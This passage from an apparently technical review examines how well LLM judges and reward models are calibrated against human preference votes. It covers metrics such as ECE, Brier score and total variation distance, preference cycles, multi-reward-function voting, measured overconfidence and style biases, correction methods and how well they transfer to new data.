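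The choice of label can also reverse the conclusion about whether a change improved calibration. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made an artificial dataset in which some items had a true split of 70 to 30 and the rest were unanimous. They applied temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to majority labels. ECE against majority labels, the usual measure, fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against sampled votes rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

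*Judging with Confidence* (Li et al.) trained judges to predict vote shares, but followed convention and computed ECE against majority labels. Untrained Gemma-2-9B, which reasoned about each pair and then wrote down its confidence, had an ECE of 0.087, and the best trained version had 0.088. Yet the trained version was clearly closer to the vote shares, with an average squared error of 0.076 instead of 0.107. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing various personas, so the figures give little evidence about people, but they show that ECE computed this way can miss such an improvement.

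### Calibrated on average, wrong on each pair

Calibrated predictions can be useless even when the labels are right. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who every day gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

An evaluator can be calibrated even if it can't choose between any two answers. Suppose it gives each answer in every preference pair a 50% chance of being the preferred one. If researchers shuffle the order of the answers, the first one wins half the time, so the evaluator is calibrated and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero apart from chance.

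The Brier score does penalize it. When an evaluator gives only a few distinct probabilities, as in the table of 100 pairs, the score splits exactly into two parts, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) shows:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - f_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} f_k(1 - f_k).$$

The left-hand sum measures calibration. The right-hand sum, called refinement, is small when the evaluator sorts pairs into groups with lopsided results. For the overconfident evaluator in that table, calibration contributes 0.0095 and refinement 0.2205, for a Brier score of 0.23. For the evaluator that always gives 50%, calibration contributes 0 and refinement 0.25. This evaluator has the better ECE (0 instead of 0.09) but the worse Brier score. The Brier ranking is more sensible because the overconfident evaluator partly predicts which answers people like.

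Refinement itself has two sources. If the evaluator's choice matches the human vote 70% of the time in some group of pairs, people could be split 70 to 30 on every pair, in which case the evaluator is perfect. Or everyone could agree on each pair and the evaluator picked the wrong answer 30% of the time, in which case it has missed a great deal. We can't tell these cases apart with only one vote per pair.

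With several votes per pair, researchers can check each item. Baan and colleagues propose the total variation distance between the evaluator's probabilities $p_c$ and the human shares $q_c$ over all the options $c$:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \lvert p_c - q_c \rvert.$$

For a preference pair, this distance is $\lvert p - q \rvert$. Suppose people prefer the first answer 90 to 10 on half the pairs in a benchmark and the second answer 90 to 10 on the other half. An evaluator that always gives 50% and one that gives the true shares both have an ECE of zero, but the first evaluator's distance is 0.4 on every pair, while the second's is zero.

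The distances for individual items also show differences that an average hides. On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling reduced the number of severe errors RoBERTa made, but also the number of items it got almost exactly right. To set a realistic standard for a good result, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated their shares as predictions. Both versions of RoBERTa made many large errors, which these simulated panels almost never did.

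This distance requires a good estimate of the share of human raters who prefer each response. With one vote per pair, it becomes the plain difference that rewards exaggeration, and a few votes per pair only partly fix this. It also treats the raters as one population, so a 50 to 50 split could hide two opposing groups that are each nearly unanimous.

Some tests measure calibration within groups of pairs, because errors in different groups can cancel out in the overall average. For example, a judge might be overconfident when one answer comes from a model in its own family and underconfident on other pairs. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such biases as failures of multicalibration, which requires an evaluator to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of pairs at once.

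A judge that is calibrated only on average may stop being calibrated when the mix of pairs changes. Suppose a judge gives 70% to its pick on every pair, and people agree with it on 90% of coding pairs and 50% of creative ones. On an even mix, people agree 70% of the time, so the judge is calibrated. On a mix that is four-fifths creative, they agree only 58% of the time. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns that this can happen even during data collection, because actively choosing which comparisons to label can expose errors that balanced out in the original mix.

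### When no single set of scores fits

A reward model scores each answer separately and uses the same score in every pair that includes that answer, which limits the probabilities it can give. For some populations, no set of scores can match how often people prefer one answer to the other in every pair. A judge that reads both answers together can give any probability to any pair, so it doesn't have this limit.

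Suppose a chatbot can give a brief, a detailed or a funny answer, and its users form three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Brief | Detailed | Funny |
| One third | Detailed | Funny | Brief |
| One third | Funny | Brief | Detailed |

Two thirds of the users prefer brief to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to funny, and two thirds prefer funny to brief. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

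Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds chance of winning requires a score difference of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. So the brief answer must score 0.69 more than the detailed one, the detailed one 0.69 more than the funny one, and the funny one 0.69 more than the brief one. These three differences add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because they start and end at the same answer's score. The best compromise gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by about 17 percentage points each time, and neither more data nor a larger model will fix this.

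The same check works in general. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds (the score differences that the vote shares require) sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

A population can fail this test even when its preferences don't form a cycle. If 60% of people rank the answers brief, detailed, funny and 40% rank them in the opposite order, every pair splits 60 to 40. But reward model scores that give 60% for brief over detailed and 60% for detailed over funny imply 69% for brief over funny, so the model can get the order right but not all the probabilities.

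Cycles are worse because they also rule out a correct order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no pair is exactly tied, scores can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. This holds for any way of turning scores into choices, not just Bradley-Terry.

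It is much less clear how often cycles occur among real chatbot answers. Liu and colleagues simulated random populations choosing among three answers and found cycles in about 6% of the populations. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. But the proof assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from a model in which no answer is overwhelmingly better or worse than another, whereas real answers include some that almost everyone dislikes. One cycle among a hundred answers also does little harm if people like the three answers in it about equally.

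Preference cycles also complicate consistency tests for judges. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is a contradiction if the judge is meant to represent one imagined rater, but all three verdicts may be correct if it is predicting what most people would choose.

### Several reward functions that vote

Halpern and colleagues propose replacing the single reward model with several, each of which casts a vote. Let reward function $r_j$ have weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The predicted share for A over B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

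$$\hat p(A,B) = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The set of functions is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share $q$, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers, is at most $\varepsilon$. In the example with brief, detailed and funny answers, three equally weighted reward functions, one for each group, predict two thirds for every pair, which exactly matches the true share.

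Although it is called calibration, this standard requires accuracy on individual pairs. An evaluator that predicted 50% for every pair would meet it only if people were evenly divided on every pair.

The main theorem shows that about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward functions are enough to predict what share of raters prefers each response, with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, however many raters there are. To prove this, suppose we draw $k$ raters at random and give each one's reward function an equal vote. If a share $q$ of all raters prefers the first response in a pair, the expected squared error for that pair is $q(1-q)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The average error across draws is therefore within this bound, so at least one draw must be too. With 25 reward functions, some set has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, which corresponds to a typical error of about ten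 percentage points. With eight functions, the theorem guarantees only a typical error of about 18 points.

The theorem assumes that each rater has consistent preferences that some available reward function can reproduce. Its guarantee holds only on average, so errors on a few pairs can be large. The theorem also shows only that a good set exists. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with all the true shares known.

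Another of their theorems concerns reward functions that encode extreme preferences, which could produce a chatbot that most people would reject. It limits the combined weight of these outliers and shows that removing them reduces accuracy only slightly. The limit is useful only where people mostly agree, because the theorem defines an outlier relative to the lowest disagreement any reward function can achieve. On MultiPref, even a function that always matched the majority would disagree with raters 37% of the time. At that level, outliers could hold more than half the weight without exceeding the theorem's limit.

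In a practical test, the researchers trained up to eight reward models per dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B. The first learned to predict the vote shares, and each later one learned to correct the remaining error. They used four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, in which ten reward models replace human raters. On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single reward function on every dataset. The gains leveled off at about six.

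That comparison is weaker than it sounds. The single reward function had to choose one answer, so it effectively predicted 0% or 100% for every pair. When a fraction $s$ of raters is in the majority, its lowest possible squared error is $(1-s)^2$. Always predicting 50% gives an error of $(s-0.5)^2$, which is lower whenever $s$ is below 0.75. The average majority was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so always predicting 50% would have beaten the single reward function by about 0.12 on MultiPref and about 0.01 on HelpSteer2. The Reddit summaries, with an average majority of 84%, are a more demanding test, but that dataset has only 3,217 pairs. A better baseline would be a single ordinary reward model with its Bradley-Terry probabilities, which Halpern and colleagues didn't include.

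Each reward model also ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, to test whether the models had learned different tastes. Their rankings correlated only weakly or moderately with one another. This fits the idea that the models represent different points of view, though models that had learned some noise would also disagree.

Even if an evaluator matches how people split on every pair of answers, those splits don't determine what people would choose from a longer list. Suppose half the population ranks a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a funny one third, and the other half ranks them in the opposite order. People then split 50 to 50 on every pair, and the detailed answer is nobody's favorite. If people were instead spread evenly over all six possible rankings, they would still split 50 to 50 on every pair, but the detailed answer would be the favorite of a third of them. A developer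 using best-of-N selection would want to know which population it was serving, and would have to ask raters to rank several answers or pick the best of them to find out.

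## How well calibrated are today's evaluators, and can they be corrected?

Evaluators are usually overconfident. Much of the evidence comes from questions with correct answers, and only a few studies compare an evaluator's probabilities with people's votes. Researchers also use "calibration" for several different measurements.

### Stated confidence and human votes

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration on the human votes in PPE. Eight judges reasoned about each pair, picked an answer and stated their confidence. Their ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.22, so their confidence differed on average by about 9 to 22 percentage points from how often people agreed with them.

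The researchers also ran each judge ten times and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. This raised the ECE of Llama 70B from 0.12 to 0.22 but lowered that of Qwen 32B from 0.19 to 0.07. Repeated runs measure how consistent a judge is, but a judge can easily give the same verdict ten times on a pair that splits people evenly.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested a newer model, gpt-5.6-terra, on ChaosNLI, where 100 people labeled the logical relation between the two sentences in each pair. The judge had to predict what share of them chose each label. The total variation distance between its predictions and the human shares was roughly 0.24, about three times the distance between one half of the raters and the other. The much older classifier RoBERTa had a similar distance, 0.22 to 0.26, though the two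 tests may not have used the same items. The judge's stated confidence averaged more than 90 out of 100 and did not indicate which predictions were wrong.

Lail also asked the judge to predict the rolls of three-sided dice from written descriptions. The judge stated an average confidence of 91 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was so informative that its predictions were almost exactly right. These tests cover one model with one style of prompt, but they suggest that a newer model's stated confidence can still be a poor guide to its errors.

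### Overconfidence on questions with a right answer

For *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 14 judges with the correct answers to JudgeBench's 350 pairs. They read each judge's confidence in several ways, including asking for it directly and counting verdicts over ten runs. These are six of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten runs |
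|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The accuracy column comes from the runs in which judges stated their confidence. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence. For 13 of the 14 judges, this sum is between 82% and 95%, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. Good and bad judges apparently stated similar confidence, so the good ones were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often.

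Some of the overconfidence may come from the scoring. Guessing on a single pair earns 50%, so Mistral-Nemo's 20% is suspiciously low. Li and colleagues write in *Judging with Confidence* that JudgeBench's official protocol shows each pair in both orders and combines the two verdicts. If a judge has to be right both times and has an independent 70% chance each time, it will score 49%. If it states 70% confidence, it will look 21 points overconfident despite being perfectly calibrated on each verdict.

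These results also can't show whether a judge's confidence is justified on matters of taste, such as the goldfish poems.

### Reward models on disputed pairs

An evaluator that predicts preference shares should be less decisive on pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models trained from Llama-3-8B and two larger public ones. They sorted held-out pairs by human votes into "agreed" pairs, where nobody opposed the majority's choice; "tied" pairs, where most raters called a tie; and "disputed" pairs, where raters diverged in the sense used earlier.

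One reward model learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, averaged over raters. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was:

| Type of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 |
| Disputed | 1.22 |
| Strongly disputed | 1.34 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models score disputed pairs much like agreed ones. In these figures, disputed pairs fall about halfway between ties and agreed preferences. But the gap between the two answers' scores was wider on strongly disputed pairs, where each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better, than on disputed pairs as a whole. If the scores reflected disagreement among raters, the gap should have been narrower on the strongly disputed pairs.

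On MultiPref, the public reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave its preferred answer an average probability of 84% on agreed pairs, where no rater opposed the majority, and 76% on ties. A smaller Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave 79% and 66%. Training it on every rater's vote instead reduced these to 67% and 58%. In theory, this should move its probabilities closer to the share of raters who prefer each answer, but it also made the model much less certain about agreed pairs.

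Lower confidence is useful only if it appears on the pairs people disagree about. To check this, the researchers treated a small gap between scores as a prediction of disagreement. They evaluated these predictions with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the ordinary reward models, including those trained on every vote, scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

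The team then trained reward models that predict a range of opinions about each answer. One version predicts an average score and a variance, so an answer that some people love and others hate gets a high variance. It identified controversial pairs with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred answer about as accurately as an ordinary model. Another version predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, and it reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both versions did better than chance, but not well enough for a developer to rely on them to tell whether a particular pair is controversial.

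AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt named a winner on 73% of agreed pairs, 74% of disputed pairs and 43% of ties. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner on 65% of agreed pairs and 57% of disputed pairs. Nobody had asked the judge for a probability, so naming a winner isn't necessarily a mistake when people split 60 to 40.

### Infinity-Chat and answers of similar quality

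A larger study collected enough votes to estimate the split on each item. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For 50 of these prompts they gathered 31,250 human labels:

| Task | Items per prompt | Raters per item | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score an answer from 1 to 5 | 15 answers | 25 | 18,750 |
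| Compare two answers | 10 pairs | 25 | 12,500 |

Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The language models' scores came from perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. For all three kinds of model, scores correlated less strongly with human ratings when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues describe this as poorer calibration.

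Part of the fall is a statistical effect of choosing such answers. A correlation depends on how widely the items vary. Height predicts success at basketball much better in the whole population than among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Suppose an evaluator's scores have a correlation of $r$ with human ratings, and a subset has $u$ times the original standard deviation of those ratings. If the evaluator's errors stay the same size, the correlation in the subset is

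$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

To select answers of similar quality, the researchers removed those with unusually high or low average ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the strictest filter would keep about 82% of the answers and reduce the ratings' standard deviation to 69% of its original value. A correlation of 0.50 would then fall to 0.37, even if the evaluator behaved the same way.

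The same problem affects the disputed pairs. If $a$ raters prefer one answer, $b$ prefer the other and $t$ call a tie, out of $n$ in total, the study's measure of disagreement is

$$D = 1-\frac{\max(a,b)+t/2}{n} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{|a-b|}{n}\right).$$

The expression on the right shows that $D$ depends only on the difference in size between the two camps. $D$ is 0.50 if all 25 raters call a tie and 0.48 if they split 13 to 12, so a unanimous tie counts as more disputed than an almost even split. Pairs with a high $D$ are therefore those on which the average human preference is weak, and correlations would fall on such pairs for almost any evaluator.

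For single answers, Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is high when raters spread their scores over the whole scale. Entropy does identify real disagreement, but answers with widely spread scores tend to have averages near the middle, which again narrows the range of averages. The smallest of these subsets contained 15 of the 750 answers (the top 2%), and in a sample that small, chance alone typically moves a correlation by more than 0.2. The results held up under other ways of choosing the subsets, so they are less likely to depend on one particular cutoff, but any subset with a narrower range has the same problem.

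Correlation doesn't measure calibration, because it stays the same if someone triples all of an evaluator's scores. Perplexity isn't even a prediction of what people prefer. Jiang and colleagues have good reason to worry about reward models that give very different scores to equally good answers, since such a model can teach a chatbot to produce only one of them. But correlation can't detect this problem either. If people like ten answers equally, the ideal evaluator gives all ten the same score, and its correlation with the small random differences in people's ratings is zero or undefined.

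Researchers could use the dataset for a better test by converting the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers into a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one, then comparing it with the share of raters who did, leaving out ties. When people are evenly split, the share in a sample of 25 votes typically varies by about ten percentage points by chance. That is small enough to show whether a model tends to assign a 90% probability when people are divided.

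### Errors that follow style

An evaluator's confidence can also be wrong in a particular direction. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and judges overvalue length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrite those versions to remove it, so that the model had rewritten both answers in each pair. Three people compared each pair.

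On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance, but on only about 15% for lists, because people also liked the lists. AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues call this disagreement the "miscalibration rate", but it is one minus raw agreement and doesn't use probabilities. Some of it is unavoidable. If 60% of people prefer one answer in every pair, a panel of three will favor that answer only about 65% of the time, so an evaluator that always picks it will have a rate of about 35%. Comparing how often evaluators and people choose the flattering answer is more informative, because random differences between raters largely cancel out.

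The reward models probably learned some of these biases from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model trained on such preferences can learn to favor these features as a general rule, even in cases where people wouldn't.

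Making all of an evaluator's probabilities less extreme can't correct a preference for the wrong answer. If a reward model gives a jargon-filled answer an 80% chance of being preferred and only 40% of people prefer it, lowering the probability to 60% reduces the error but still favors the wrong answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the added feature was always labeled as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. This method works only on biases that developers already know about, and it could train a reward model to reject a list even when people want one.

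### What each correction needs

Most other corrections adjust an evaluator's probabilities or scores using human labels. They differ in how many labels they need and how much access to the model:

| Correction | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides score gaps by one constant | Some labeled pairs and the evaluator's scores |
| Training on vote shares | Teaches a judge to write down the share of raters who prefer an answer | Several votes per pair and the ability to train the judge |
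| Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward | Rewards a judge for probabilities that predict individual votes | One vote on each of many pairs and the ability to train the judge |
| Probe | Estimates confidence from a judge's internal activations | Labeled pairs and access to the activations |
| Quantile matching | Gives a judge's scores the same distribution as human scores | Human scores for the same task |
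| Combining judges | Has one model weigh several judges' verdicts and reasons | Several judges, but no human labels |

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) used a version of it on judges that rated two answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. If $s$ is the average difference between the ratings, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-rated answer is $\sigma(\beta s)$. They chose the constant $\beta$ to fit human votes from Chatbot Arena.

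For the judge Qwen3-32B, $\beta$ was 0.50, so a gap of two points means a 73% chance of winning, whereas setting $\beta$ to 1 would give 88%. The fitted value reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. The size of this improvement means little, because Qwen3-32B had the lowest ECE of the eight judges in the study and the starting figure depends on the arbitrary choice of $\beta = 1$. The low final error is more informative because it shows that the gaps helped predict how often people would agree. Across judges, agreement rose from 53% for the smallest gaps to 85% for gaps above four points.

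These probabilities apply only when a person picks a winner, because Kargi and Salinas left out human ties, about 40% of the votes, when they fitted $\beta$. A predicted 73% therefore doesn't mean that 73% of all users would prefer the answer.

Correcting the probabilities also improved the chatbots' overall ratings. Arena-style leaderboards use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. When the researchers counted every verdict as a full win, loss or tie, the ratings exaggerated the differences between strong and weak chatbots. The average error against human-based ratings was 45.9 points, enough to make an even matchup look like 57 to 43. Using the fitted probabilities reduced the error to 17.9 points, or about 53 to 47, but barely changed the order of the chatbots.

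### Training judges to predict votes

Li and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two kinds of training. In the first, a judge learned from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and its target was the share of votes for an answer. In the second, it learned from 50,000 prompts with one vote each. After every prediction $p$ it received the reward

$$R = 1-(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the vote went to the answer in question and 0 if it didn't. The reward is one minus the Brier score for that vote, so exaggeration doesn't pay. A reply without a readable probability earned nothing.

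The table shows the main results for two small judges. "Share error" is the average squared difference between the predicted share and the share among ten votes. Agreement and ECE use majority labels, so ECE is a poor measure here for the reasons given earlier.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: share error | Agreement | ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B: share error | Agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 | 0.157 | 72.4% | 0.169 |
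| Probabilities of "A" and "B" | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Training on vote shares | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Training on vote shares, with reasoning | 0.103 | 82.1% | 0.111 | 0.103 | 81.2% | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |
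| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.147 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward gave the lowest share error for both judges. Temperature scaling fits only a single number, but it reduced the error of the unscaled probabilities by about four-fifths as much for Gemma and two-thirds as much for Qwen. The clearest advantage of training is that it also changed which answers the judges chose, which raised agreement by 6 points for Gemma and 12 for Qwen. Temperature scaling left agreement almost unchanged.

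Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs when the researchers read its verdict from the unscaled probabilities, and on 90% after reinforcement learning with the Brier reward.

The remaining errors are large. A squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Some of this error comes from the target, because a share based on ten votes can easily be off by 10 or 15 points, but much of it comes from the judge.

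The main limitation is that the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing personas rather than from people. The experiment shows that a judge can learn to predict how one model's answers vary. The methods should in principle work on human votes too, but the experiment doesn't show whether the trained judges can predict disagreement among people. Gemini may be unanimous where people are divided, and its answers may vary for reasons unrelated to human taste.

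Li and colleagues also conclude that many pairs with one vote each are more useful than fewer pairs with ten votes each. Both setups used the same total number of votes but different training methods, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of spreading votes across more pairs from the effect of the training method.

### Corrections that leave the judge unchanged

A probe can improve a judge's calibration without retraining the judge. Radharapu and colleagues recorded a judge's activations at the last token it processed. They then fitted a linear model that uses these activations to estimate the probability that the verdict is right, with the Brier score as the loss. On PPE's human votes, this lowered the ECE of Llama 70B from 0.12 to 0.05. For Qwen 32B, the probe gave an ECE of 0.08, which was slightly worse than the ECE from ten repeated runs but took about a tenth of the compute.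 Outside developers can't use this method on most commercial judges, because companies that offer a model only through an online service normally don't reveal its activations.

Combining judges requires no access to their internals. Tian and colleagues gave one model the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of several judges and asked it for a final decision on each JudgeBench pair. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.06. The gain in accuracy is large enough to explain the better calibration without any drop in the model's confidence. The method depends heavily on which model makes the final decision. GPT-4o stayed at 50% accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than on its own. A majority vote among the judges reached 80%, with an ECE of 0.11.

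When judges give scores on a scale, quantile matching can correct a tendency to be too generous or too harsh. It replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile. Suppose a judge gives 40% of answers a 4 or lower, while people give 20% a 2 or lower and 45% a 3 or lower. The 40th percentile of the human scores is 3, so the judge's 4 becomes a 3.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways to correct judges' scores on five datasets with human scores from 1 to 5. Quantile matching ranked first overall. It reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and raised the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%. The correlation between the judges' rankings and people's stayed at 0.49, because quantile matching can't reverse the order of two answers. It therefore can't correct a judge that prefers the wrong one. It also corrects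 only the overall distribution of scores, which isn't the same as calibration in the strict sense. A judge that scored at random would match the human distribution if it used each score as often as people do.

### Separating disagreement from ignorance

As noted earlier, a prediction of 50% can reflect either divided opinion or the judge's own ignorance. More human votes can reduce only the ignorance. Lail's method tries to tell the two apart by treating the judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of human votes. If the judge predicts a share $q$, its prediction is worth $\lambda$ votes, and $c$ of $n$ real raters choose the label, the combined estimate is

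$$\hat p = \frac{\lambda q + c}{\lambda+n}.$$

On ChaosNLI, each of the judge's predictions was worth about five human votes. If the judge predicts that 80% of people will choose a label and two out of five raters choose it, the combined estimate is $(5 \times 0.8 + 2)/(5+5)$, or 60%. As more people vote, the estimate depends less on the judge and becomes more certain, but the disagreement among people remains.

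Lail used this to choose which tenth of the items should get more human labels. Choosing the items where uncertainty due to the judge's lack of knowledge seemed highest reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for the items that looked most uncertain overall. But choosing the items with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, and the difference from 15.0 is too small to matter. The judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on all items, so the method added little to the label counts. It could be more useful where a judge is much more reliable on some subjects than others, but Lail found no public dataset on which to test this.

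### Do corrections work on new data?

A correction learned on one dataset can fail on another if the evaluator is right more or less often there. Radharapu and colleagues fitted their probes on PPE and tested them on JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table gives the ECE for two of the judges:

| Test data | Llama 70B: stated | Llama 70B: probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Qwen 32B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
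| PPE, human votes | 0.121 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| PPE, correct answers | 0.131 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench (new) | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench (new) | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

The probes improved calibration on JudgeBench but worsened it on RewardBench. RewardBench is easier, so the judges' high confidence was justified there, while the probes were underconfident because they had been trained on harder questions. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be desirable in medicine or law, where confident mistakes are harmful. They may be right, but a probe that gives 80% confidence when the judge is right 90% of the time is miscalibrated, and it would send some good verdicts to human reviewers unnecessarily.

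The constant $\beta$ that Kargi and Salinas fitted transferred better. They fitted it on one set of Arena votes, then applied it to a set with newer chatbots and to votes from a French site. For five judges, the average Elo error was 23.9 points on the newer votes and 32.3 on the French ones. Refitting $\beta$ on each dataset would have reduced these errors only slightly, to 23.0 and 32.0.

Those averages exclude two Qwen judges that failed on the French data. The size of their score gaps barely predicted whether people would agree with them, which no value of $\beta$ can fix. Refitting $\beta$ pushed all their probabilities toward 50%, which reduced their Elo errors but made their rankings less accurate. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.81 to 0.58.

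Even for the five good judges, the study's margins of error were too narrow on new data. Kargi and Salinas set them using conformal prediction, which measures how far judge-based ratings missed human ones in the past and makes each interval wide enough to cover 90% of those misses. These intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time on the newer Arena data and 82% on the French data. Updating them with human ratings of some chatbots from the new data raised both figures to about 94%.

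On four of the five datasets that Subasic and colleagues used, most quantile-matching corrections came close to their best results with at most a quarter of the available human scores. None did so on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric. A judge may be too generous under one rubric and too harsh under another, and a single adjustment can't correct both.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues tested their judges on new human data from PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs with three human votes each. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority on 73.2% of the pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This agreement doesn't show whether the judge's probabilities match the human votes, which is what calibration requires. The benefit of the training is also unknown, because the published comparison has no result for Gemma before training.

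Before collecting human votes on new data, developers can swap the order of the two answers in each comparison and check whether the judge changes its preference. When Kargi and Salinas did this with the French comparisons, Qwen3-32B changed its preferred answer on 46.8% of them, a clear warning that its score gaps were unreliable. The other Qwen judge was more consistent but still failed, and only human votes revealed the problem.

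## Do the results hold across cultures, languages and social groups?

In Kargi and Salinas's study, the judge Qwen3-32B had the lowest calibration error on Arena votes but failed on votes from a French site. The failure could have at least three causes: the judge may read French poorly, it may lack facts and norms that French users take for granted, or French users may want different things from a chatbot than Arena users do. Each cause needs a different remedy, but most benchmarks don't show which one is responsible.

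*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which culture, language and social group all matter. A user shows a chatbot a picture of a clock and asks, "Should I gift this?" In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as one for attending a funeral, so the gift is taboo in Chinese-speaking communities. To judge answers in Chinese, an evaluator has to distinguish clear Chinese from garbled Chinese and recognize the taboo. Even then, it may not be able to predict whether people in Taiwan prefer a firm warning or a brief remark that some relatives might mind, and people there may disagree with each other.

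### Translated benchmarks test language

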